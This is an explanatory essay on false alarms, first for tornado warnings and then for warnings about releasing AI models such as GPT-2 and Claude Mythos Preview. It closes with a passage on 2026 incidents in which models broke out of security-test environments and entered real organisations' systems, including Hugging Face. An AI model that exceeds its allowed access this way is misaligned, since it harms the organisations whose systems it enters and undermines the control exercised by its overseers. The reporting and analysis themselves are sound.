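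A warning counts as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. This includes cases where a tornado passes just outside the area, arrives ten minutes after the warning expires, or touches down but nobody can confirm it. In some of the 75 false alarms in the table, a tornado would have come frighteningly close to people who heard the warning.

### Why fewer false alarms mean more missed tornadoes

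Storms that are about to produce a tornado usually show stronger signs of it than other storms, but the two groups overlap. Forecasters have to choose how much evidence to require before they warn. If they require more, they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. To reduce both errors at once, they need science or equipment that separates the two groups more clearly. Brooks and Correia think a new radar system probably did this in the early 1990s.

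The Weather Service appears to have raised its threshold for issuing tornado warnings in 2012, after a deadly tornado in Joplin, Missouri, led to calls for fewer false alarms. The share of tornadoes with advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016, mostly because forecasters missed more of the weaker ones. The false alarm ratio also fell, but forecasters became no better at distinguishing storms that would produce tornadoes from those that wouldn't. Brooks and Correia inferred the change in threshold from these statistics. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had not faced the same pressure, hardly changed that year, which supports their inference.

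They also calculate that when the false alarm ratio is near 75%, lowering it reduces the probability of detection by about twice as many percentage points. In the table above, cutting the ratio by five points would therefore reduce detection by about ten. Forecasters would issue about 71 warnings, 21 right and 50 false, and 15 tornadoes would come without a warning. That is 25 fewer false alarms than in the table, but four more tornadoes without a warning.

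### When a warning that is probably wrong is worth obeying

The fire service's rule, to act when the probability exceeds the cost divided by the avoidable loss (*C* / *L*), also applies to a family that hears a tornado warning. Suppose a tornado follows 25% of warnings and hits one in 100 homes in the warned area, and that going to the basement saves a life in one of every 100 homes hit. With these invented figures, each trip to the basement has a one-in-40,000 chance of saving a life. If each trip takes the family half an hour, that is 20,000 hours for each life saved, or about two years and three months. Most people would accept spending that much time to save a life, even though nearly all their trips would be unnecessary.

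The rule also implies that a good warning system can give many false alarms. If acting costs one-fiftieth of the loss it avoids, forecasters should warn whenever the chance of the event is above 2%. Of the warnings they issue right at that threshold, 98% will be false alarms. The overall ratio will be lower because the evidence for some warnings is much stronger, but a ratio of 75% isn't by itself evidence that forecasters warn too often. In PrepareCenter's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Brenda Mackie, who has studied warning fatigue in Australian bushfires, compares a warning to fire insurance, which homeowners don't consider a mistake just because their house never burned down.

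The calculation changes if a false alarm makes people less likely to respond next time. If *F* is the harm that each false alarm does in this way, a warning is worth issuing when

p > (C + F) / (L + F)

With *C* = 1, *L* = 50 and no harm from false alarms, the threshold is 2%. If each false alarm does four times as much harm as the cost of acting (*F* = 4), the threshold rises to about 9%. Forecasters should then warn less often, although about 91% of the warnings they issue at the threshold would still be false alarms. How much less often depends on the size of *F*, which researchers who study crying wolf try to estimate.

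### The false alarm effect and warning fatigue

People might respond less to a warning because earlier ones were false alarms, which is called the false alarm effect. They might also respond less because they have had so many warnings, or such long ones, which is called warning fatigue and can happen whether or not the warnings proved right. For example, residents could tire of warnings during a long bushfire season even if a fire followed every one.

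Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the false alarm effect in the laboratory by threatening participants with painful shocks and then cancelling them. Each false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy. But people may find it easier to forgive a forecaster, who has no control over where a tornado goes, than an experimenter who decides whether to give a shock.

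The town of Carnation, Washington, is a real case closer to Breznitz's experiments. Between 2020 and 2024, residents heard eight false alarms from a siren meant to warn them that an upstream dam has failed. A crew working on the system set off the first one by accident, and people fled or prepared to die. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded, and told Nautilus that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. After eight alarms and no flood, residents had learned that the siren was faulty. People have less reason to doubt tornado warnings, since a tornado follows about one in four of them.

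Mackie distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones. She writes that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why an alarm was false. But in her bushfire work, she draws on Breznitz to note that people who acted on a false alarm can feel foolish and think their preparations were wasted.

People can tire of phone alerts even when none of them are false alarms. US authorities sent more than 84,000 alerts through the national wireless system in its first decade. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, told Nautilus that someone who gets too many alerts about missing people might switch alerts off and then miss one about a deadly tornado.

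Lim and colleagues' surveys give some evidence on whether people tire of tornado warnings. Their participants lived in counties that had received an average of about 13 tornado warnings over five years, or two to three a year. People in counties with more warnings were no less likely to say they had taken protective action. But because warnings were this infrequent, the surveys can't show how people would respond to one every week.

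Shortening warnings to reduce fatigue can raise the false alarm ratio. In 2012 the Weather Service also began issuing more warnings that lasted about 30 minutes and fewer that lasted 45. People spend less time in shelters when warnings are short, but if a tornado arrives after 35 minutes, a 30-minute warning counts as a false alarm.

### Casualties and interviews that suggest an effect

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for the false alarm effect by comparing deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. They controlled for other influences, such as the strength of the tornado and how early the warning came. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference from the average), they estimated 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The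 result held when they defined the areas and periods differently.

This is the best evidence that the effect leads to deaths, because it is based on actual casualties. But casualty records don't show whether anyone who died had heard the warning and ignored it. Areas with high false alarm ratios may also differ in ways the analysis did not account for, such as how many people have a safe place nearby.

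*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), based on a large regional survey, found that people who thought warnings were less accurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. A comparison with official records showed that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes in their area. These findings support each step of the explanation that false alarms reduce trust and that lower trust weakens the response. However, the distrust could also come first, because someone who already distrusts the agency may be more likely to remember its mistakes. People may also behave differently when a real siren sounds.

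Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in US counties, usually within a few weeks of a tornado or tornado warning there, to ask about the event. They completed 804 interviews after 17 events. Only 11% of the sample responded, and women, white people and those over 65 were overrepresented.

On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% of the people interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the official ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Even so, for each ten-point increase in the ratio, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower. If half the residents would otherwise have acted, this would reduce the share to about 45%. The odds of taking shelter instead of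 doing nothing fell by about 39%.

It is hard to see how false alarms could change people's behaviour without changing how common they think false alarms are. Perhaps people pick up local habits, such as waiting to see what the neighbours do, without keeping count of false alarms. The result could also be a coincidence, because the analysis covered only 17 events and so had at most 17 different county false-alarm ratios. A few unusual counties could have produced the pattern, however many people the researchers interviewed in each. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" and call for other researchers to check the result.

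### Surveys that find no effect

Lim and colleagues ran a much larger test in the summer of 2016, with four online surveys of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states, where most US tornado deaths occur. Unlike Trainor and colleagues, they deliberately included mobile-home residents, whose homes offer little protection from a tornado.

On average, participants guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms. The actual average for their counties was 87–88%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning over the previous five years had been a false alarm. Their guesses had almost no relationship to the true figures, with correlations of 0.013 in one pair of surveys and 0.009 in the other.

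The actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a tornado warning, either. This null result was fairly precise, which makes it less likely that the study was just too small to detect an effect. Based on the published estimates, the 95% confidence interval for a ten-point increase in the ratio runs from 3% lower odds of acting to 15% higher odds in one pair of surveys, and from 6% lower to 13% higher in the other. Trainor and colleagues' estimate of 18% lower odds is outside both ranges.

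County ratios depend on few warnings, which is one reason for caution. If a county's long-run ratio is 75%, there is still about a one-in-three chance that its next four warnings will all be false alarms, giving it a ratio of 100%. Such chance differences would partly hide any real effect. Trainor and colleagues used only about three years of records for each county, so their ratios are probably even less reliable.

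Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. The same was true of people who thought warnings were more accurate, which is puzzling because the two beliefs sound like opposites. People who follow the weather closely might notice both accurate warnings and false alarms, and also be readier to act. Some participants may also have given high answers to every question. Neither explanation would mean that more false alarms make people safer.

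Most participants (58%) agreed that false alarms make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 44% agreed that false alarms make them more critical of warnings, and 55% that false alarms make them look for more information before deciding what to do. Looking for more information might be sensible before a hurricane, but before a tornado it can use up most of the warning time. From 2012 to 2016, when forecasters warned of a tornado in advance, it arrived about 16 minutes later on average.

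### How casualty records and surveys can disagree

Lim and colleagues counted any physical response as protective action, including collecting supplies. Someone who fetched a torch and then stood at the window would count as having acted, but might still be killed. False alarms could therefore make people slower to reach a safe place without changing how many report taking protective action. Consistent with this, Trainor and colleagues found a larger effect on sheltering than on protective action in general.

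A small change in behaviour can also cause many more deaths. Suppose that 80% of people in a tornado's path take shelter, and that the rest are ten times as likely to die. If the share who shelter falls to 75%, deaths rise by 16%, which is within Simmons and Sutter's range. Lim and colleagues' surveys were large enough that they would probably have detected a five-point drop in the share of people who said they acted, but they could easily have missed a similar drop in the share who reached a safe place in time.

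Surveys also leave out the people who died, and survivors may misremember what they did or give answers that sound responsible. Lim and colleagues asked about past events, while Trainor and colleagues called people within weeks of the event. The studies also cover different periods. Simmons and Sutter's data end in 2004, eight years before phone alerts began, and people who can check a radar map on their phone may rely less on their memory of past warnings.

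These differences could explain the conflict, but they don't show which study is right. Each study compares people in different places, which differ in many ways besides their false alarm ratios. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by randomly assigning people to more or fewer false alarms.

### Experiments on crying wolf

In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, 354 participants looked after a town's roads in winter. In each trial, they saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a computer program, then decided whether to pay for salt or risk ice. Participants who got more false alarms followed the advice less, and the effect was moderate. But Lim and colleagues note that lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly increase compliance. Forecasters might therefore gain little from issuing somewhat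 fewer false alarms, even if issuing many more might do harm.

People were more likely to trust and comply with warnings that included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 2,000 people in the UK. In each of ten rounds, or "seasons", participants started with 500 points, worth £5, which they would lose if the season was extreme. They saw the forecast probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and stated how many points they would pay for full protection. One round, picked at random, determined their bonus.

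The researchers gave one group accurate forecasts, another group forecasts that produced many false alarms, and a third group forecasts that missed many extreme seasons. They didn't tell participants how accurate the forecasts were. In the last round all three groups got accurate forecasts, so the researchers could see how past errors affected the amount people would pay:

| Forecasts in the first nine rounds | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
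|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many missed alarms | 349 points | 202 points |

About 58% of warnings in the false alarm group had been wrong, compared with 25% in the accurate group. This difference reduced the average offer after a warning by only 25 points, or 8%, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. The forecast probability generally had a larger effect than past errors did, and people in the false alarm group still offered more when the probability was higher.

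These participants could reasonably have cut their offers by much more. Extreme seasons had followed 75% of warnings in the accurate group but only 42% in the false alarm group. Someone who offered exactly the average loss expected from each record would have offered about 373 points in the accurate group and 211 in the false alarm group. Participants' actual offers were also lower in the false alarm group, but by only about a sixth as much.

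False alarms in the first three rounds reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues conclude that people do not regain trust in a warning once they have lost it. However, the experiment took ten minutes on average, so it can't show whether a false alarm still matters a year later. The participants also risked a few pounds rather than their lives.

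People who had experienced many missed alarms, by contrast, offered more for protection whether or not they got a warning, presumably because they had learned that the forecasts understated the danger. They also gave less weight to the exact probability after a warning, so they were more likely to spend too much when the risk was fairly low. An agency that reduces false alarms by missing more events may therefore make the public less attentive to its forecasts.

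### Close calls

In the official count, a warning is a false alarm whether no tornado formed or one passed a mile outside the warned area. Barnes and colleagues proposed in 2007 that warning accuracy should instead be rated on a continuum, with close calls between hits and complete false alarms. A close call can be evidence that the forecaster's judgement was sound, even though the warning is recorded as a failure.

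Trainor and colleagues' interviews suggest that the public makes a similar distinction. Asked to describe a false alarm, 41% of people described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7% described a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. People who are asked how common false alarms are, without being given a definition, are therefore judging different things, which may be one reason their answers match the official ratio so poorly.

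Researchers also disagree about terms. Mackie's briefing note defines a "near miss" as a potentially harmful event that came without a warning but did no harm. By that definition, a tornado that skirts a warned town is not a near miss, though many residents would call it one. Mackie advises agencies to explain publicly why each false alarm or near miss happened.

A close call could make people more or less careful. Residents who see a wrecked barn across the valley may take the next warning more seriously, or conclude that their own side is safe. Even a complete false alarm can affect people differently. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned everyone in the state that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to correct the alert. In a later survey, at least one person said they could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more willing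 to take precautions next time.

### How large an effect to plan for

When the false alarm ratio is ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone takes protective action could be anywhere from unchanged to about a fifth lower. The effect on sheltering could be larger, but the evidence for this comes from 17 events. Simmons and Sutter's estimate of 12–29% more deaths is serious enough to consider, but the evidence is too indirect to settle the question.

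Even if the larger estimates are right, forecasters have little reason to accept more missed tornadoes. In the earlier example, a five-point cut in the false alarm ratio reduced the number of tornadoes with a warning from 25 to 21. Suppose 100 people live in the path of each tornado, and half of them act if there is a warning. Before the cut, 1,250 people act. If Trainor and colleagues' main estimate is right, the cut raises the share of warned people who act to about 52.5%, but only about 1,100 people act because four more tornadoes come without a warning. With their larger estimate for sheltering, about 1,180 do.

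This comparison treats all tornadoes alike, although the additional missed ones would probably be mostly weak and less likely to kill anyone. Simmons and Sutter did count casualties, and their results suggest that the Weather Service could not reduce them by accepting more missed tornadoes for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a warning when they are undecided, but not to warn of every possible tornado.

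Other influences on behaviour may matter more than false alarms. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, the odds of taking protective action were less than half as high for people without a family emergency plan as for people with one. The researchers would expect a difference that large from a 38-point increase in the false alarm ratio. Careful people may be more likely both to make a plan and to take shelter, so persuading everyone to make a plan might help less than this suggests. But unlike raising the threshold for warnings, encouraging plans would not leave more tornadoes without a warning.

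## Warnings at the release of AI models

AI developers sometimes announce a new model but hold it back because people might misuse it, which is a much looser kind of warning than a tornado warning. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Neither company said how likely the harm was, and critics accused both of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

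### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would release only a much smaller version, because it could imagine people using the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and fraudulent messages. It gave no probabilities or dates for these misuses. The company called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure" the decision was right. The announcement also reported that even on familiar topics such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable text only about half the time.

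*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, describes a largely negative reaction from researchers, some of whom thought OpenAI wanted media hype. Others defended the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, so that people could study each one before the next came out. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless its research partners' findings or misuse of the latest version led it to change that plan. By then it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

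The full GPT-2 model came out in November, when OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, hardly more than the 6.72 for the version already public. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Its detection program caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. Some misuse could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

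### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic warned about vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use, and exploits, which are the programs or inputs that use them. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, and wrote that the fallout "could be severe". It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software first.

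Anthropic gave no date for "not be long" and no probability for "could be severe". Its engineers were more precise about what the model had done. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. They expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might have the advantage at first. They could not publish the details of the vulnerabilities because more than 99% had no fix yet, and they acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

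Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reflected the alarm over Claude Mythos. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* stated without qualification that the model could take over a full system. The British government's AI Security Institute was more careful. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, said the model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

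On 22 May, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the new safeguards sent questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. A version with fewer safeguards went to a limited group of defenders.

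According to a photo caption in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Anthropic had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, so the June release was less of a reversal than the caption suggests. The weakness in its warning was that neither the April announcement nor the May update gave a test that the safeguards would have to pass. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the danger had fallen in the 18 days before the release or the company had accepted more of it.

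### How well the Mythos warning held up

On 11 June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Some sceptics had considered the two models equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests.

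This supports the part of the warning that mattered most to Anthropic. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build complete attacks had concerned them more than its ability to find vulnerabilities, and that it was a main reason for the restricted release.

The evidence for a leap in finding vulnerabilities is weaker. At 21 large software organisations, the number of severe vulnerabilities made public was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In a later count, Epoch AI found that the June number was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the announcement. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so many more people were looking. Earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability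 and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked code library that developers had already examined with other AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding vulnerabilities were probably fewer false positives and better identification of which vulnerabilities mattered.

Data on attacks are less alarming. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) checked 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help against his company's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Fourteen (1.3%) were on the list, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities published in that half-year. He called the impact so far "real but modest". However, his count does not directly test Anthropic's warning that attackers would use AI. It covers vulnerabilities that AI helped to find, mostly for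 people trying to fix them, and leaves out those that people found without AI, even if criminals used AI to exploit them.

Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyberattacks, looked at attackers more directly and found that AI mostly added to their existing methods in the first half of 2026. Both companies' figures cover only the first few months after the warning, and exploitation is often discovered long after a vulnerability is published.

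### What would count as a false alarm?

Everyone who calculates the false alarm ratio for tornado warnings is counting tornadoes. For Mythos Preview, the ratio depends on which event the warning is supposed to predict:

| Event | Warnings that were right | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The vulnerability is real | 1,587 of 1,752 | 9% |
| The vulnerability is real and severe | 1,094 of 1,752 | 38% |
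| Attackers have used the vulnerability | 1 of 126 | 99% |

The first two rows cover vulnerabilities in open-source software that the model had rated severe and human reviewers had checked by 22 May. The last row uses Garrity's count of Anthropic's findings that had an entry in the main public catalogue by July. A supporter could correctly quote the 9%, and a critic the 99%. But the 99% is not an error rate, because Anthropic reports vulnerabilities so that somebody will fix them before attackers use them.

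A tornado follows the same path whether or not anyone hears the siren, but a developer that restricts a model changes the chance of the harm it warned about, which makes the warning hard to check afterwards. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a major attack within a year if it releases a model freely, and a 2% chance if it restricts the model. If it restricts the model and no major attack occurs that year, the outcome is consistent with the 2% estimate but does not test the 10% estimate.

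Even if GPT-2 or Mythos Preview had been released without restrictions, a year without an attack would be only weak evidence that the warning about it was a false alarm. If the developer put the chance of an attack that year at 10% and a sceptic put it at 1%, the probabilities of a year without one would be 90% and 99%, respectively. Such a year would favour the sceptic's estimate by only 1.1 to one.

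Similar models that were released give some evidence of what would have happened without the restriction. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had come out without a cyber catastrophe. That is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at building exploits than the restricted model. OpenAI could watch how people used the smaller versions of GPT-2, but it had worried about the full version.

Testers can check a claim about capability without waiting for an attack. Judged by such tests, Anthropic was right about exploits, but its claim of a leap in finding vulnerabilities remains unproven. OpenAI was right that people could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda. These results do not determine whether the precautions were worthwhile, because the cost-loss rule can justify protection against an event that will probably not happen.

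When a warning has no date, people can disagree about whether it came true. In November 2019, the warning about GPT-2 looked like a false alarm. By 2026, the International AI Safety Report found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, and a defender of OpenAI could say that the warning had come true. But by then there were much more capable models, and OpenAI's decision was about GPT-2.

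People can also do harm by acting on a warning. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, US air traffic, several banks and a classified network at the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence told Congress these were separate failures "associated with maintenance and technical changes", and not an attack. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) describes a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, that the failures came from attempts to fix weaknesses that AI models had identified. If that report is correct, the outages were harm caused by responding to a warning, not the attack Anthropic warned about.

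### Writing a warning that people can score

A developer could make its warning checkable by stating an event, a date, a probability and any condition on which the probability depends. In April 2026 Anthropic might have published forecasts like these, in which all the figures are invented:

| Event | Date | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers confirm at least 1,000 of the model's findings as severe | 7 October 2026 | None | 90% |
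| Another developer's model matches Mythos Preview on a named exploit benchmark | 7 April 2027 | None | 85% |
| An attack with an AI-built exploit closes a bank, hospital or power company for a day | 7 April 2027 | Somebody releases a model this capable without cybersecurity safeguards by 1 October 2026 | 15% |
| The same attack | 7 April 2027 | Nobody does | 3% |

Anyone could score the first two forecasts regardless of what Anthropic did with its model. The first would have come true by 22 May, when the number of confirmed severe findings was 1,094. Only one of the last two would be scored, depending on whether somebody released such a model. Dozens of such warnings from several developers might show whether the probabilities are reliable. Policymakers could also see from the gap between 15% and 3% how much the developer thinks safeguards help, which neither company told them.

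The developer should name an independent judge in advance, because attackers rarely reveal how they built an exploit. It should also publish the forecasts before it knows how the release has gone.

Carlini and colleagues used hashes for details that were too dangerous to publish immediately. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once the document is public, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic promised to publish the details behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability. Developers could use the same method for forecasts that might help attackers.

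A hash doesn't prove that a vulnerability is severe, and the promise to publish works only if outsiders check that the developer keeps it. Garrity found in July that Anthropic had not updated its public list of hashes since launching it in May, although more than 150 findings had passed their deadline. Anthropic later added a large batch, and the list had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Anthropic (2026) cautioned that an entry's date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared.

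### Are people tiring of AI warnings?

Researchers do not appear to have tested for a false alarm effect with AI, in which people who have received false warnings respond less to later ones. Claims that "crying wolf" about AI will make the public stop listening therefore rest on an analogy with tornado warnings, and studies of those warnings have produced conflicting results.

The closest experiments test a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about immediate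 harms than about catastrophe throughout. They saw the headlines in a single sitting, so the experiments don't measure the effect of seeing such headlines for years.

Opinion polls show no obvious collapse in concern about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. These surveys came before Mythos Preview, so they do not measure how the public reacted to that warning or to other events in 2026. A steady average could also hide some people growing tired of warnings while others hear them for the first time. People can also tell pollsters they are concerned but still ignore requests to update their software.

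In November 2026, a long thread about the outages by Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, drew more than a million views. She wrote that her information did not contradict the official explanation of faulty updates. But the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, featured a "vulnpocalypse". Alarming messages about AI can evidently still find an audience. By contrast, *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it* (Ward, 2026) describes an October alert about software that needed updating. These are two anecdotes, and the difference in attention may have more to do with what makes a good story than with warning fatigue.

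Open-source software maintainers, many of them volunteers, are the closest example of warning fatigue. Anthropic acknowledged in May that several maintainers could not keep up with the reports they received, and that some had asked it to slow down. About nine in ten of Mythos Preview's checked findings were real, so its false alarms cannot be the main reason for the overload. But maintainers were also receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people. Their requests are evidence of overload rather than of maintainers no longer taking warnings seriously.

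### Are the warnings marketing?

A warning that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises its power. Security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and complained that the press had repeated the company's claims uncritically. An expert quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden", since outsiders could not evaluate the model. In 2019 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar but milder complaint about GPT-2. He applauded the gradual release, which his own institute had also adopted for a model, but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

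Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in MIT Technology Review that the field would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them. This is a reasonable defence of the staged release, but it does not address Etzioni's point about publicity. Carlini and colleagues offered the hashes as a way to hold themselves accountable. This addresses the point more directly, because outsiders can eventually check what was hashed.

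The money involved doesn't establish Anthropic's motive for the warning, and a profit motive wouldn't make the warning false. Anthropic's credits and its $4 million in donations to open-source security groups were real costs, and it gave up sales by not offering the model to everyone. But the credits also introduced the model to dozens of large organisations, which would later pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

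Independent testing is more useful because it can check a claim whatever the motive behind it. The AI Security Institute, which sells no models, confirmed a real advance and stated what its simulation left out. Epoch AI separated the strong claim about exploits from the weaker one about finding vulnerabilities. Schneier had said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, which is firmer than Epoch AI's conclusion and does not address exploits. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, whose own video some critics had found alarmist, gave a 50% chance that they had. His estimate would have been more informative if he had said which capability he meant.

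Software maintainers provide another check. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that hired experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two samples differ, and maintainers may play down faults in their own software, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on reviewers the AI developer has chosen and paid. Garrity has an interest too, since his company sells vulnerability data.

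### What readers can do with a warning

The most useful warnings in Project Glasswing were the private reports to maintainers. Each report describes a vulnerability and how to reproduce it, and the maintainer usually has 90 days before the details become public. Severe vulnerabilities took two weeks to fix on average, but most disclosed vulnerabilities still had no known fix. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reported that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of fixes for 97, or 6%. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%.

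Maintainers receive so many reports that they need to know which to deal with first. If Claude rates nine in ten as high or critical, its ratings hardly help them choose. Anthropic could add to each report an estimate of the chance that attackers will use the vulnerability within a given time, and later publish how often they did. Thousands of such forecasts would be enough to test calibration within a year or two.

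People who run computer networks got more general advice that they could still act on. Carlini and colleagues told them to install security updates faster, and the AI Security Institute recommended strict access controls and thorough logs. According to Garrity, the US cybersecurity agency CISA now advises fixing the most dangerous vulnerabilities within as little as three days. The November outages are a reason to reserve that speed for the worst cases, since a rushed update can bring a system down.

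The warning that "the fallout could be severe" didn't help anyone else decide what to do. Carlini and colleagues recommended turning on automatic updates wherever possible, which most people with a phone or laptop can do in a minute. But that advice was near the end of a long technical post and missing from the main announcement.

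## Disclosures of AI incidents in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google had to explain incidents in which their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. These disclosures concerned events that had already happened, unlike the warnings of possible harm that developers gave when they held back GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. The basic events were soon clear, but the reasons for the models' behaviour were much less certain.

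### Events, discoveries and disclosures

All three companies used tests from Irregular, a firm that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. In these tests, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. The models should have had no internet access, but a setup error left them connected.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then began reviewing its own records on 23 July, found three incidents the next day and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Reuters later reported Meta's case in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed three intrusions only after the Wall Street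 Journal had learned of them, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

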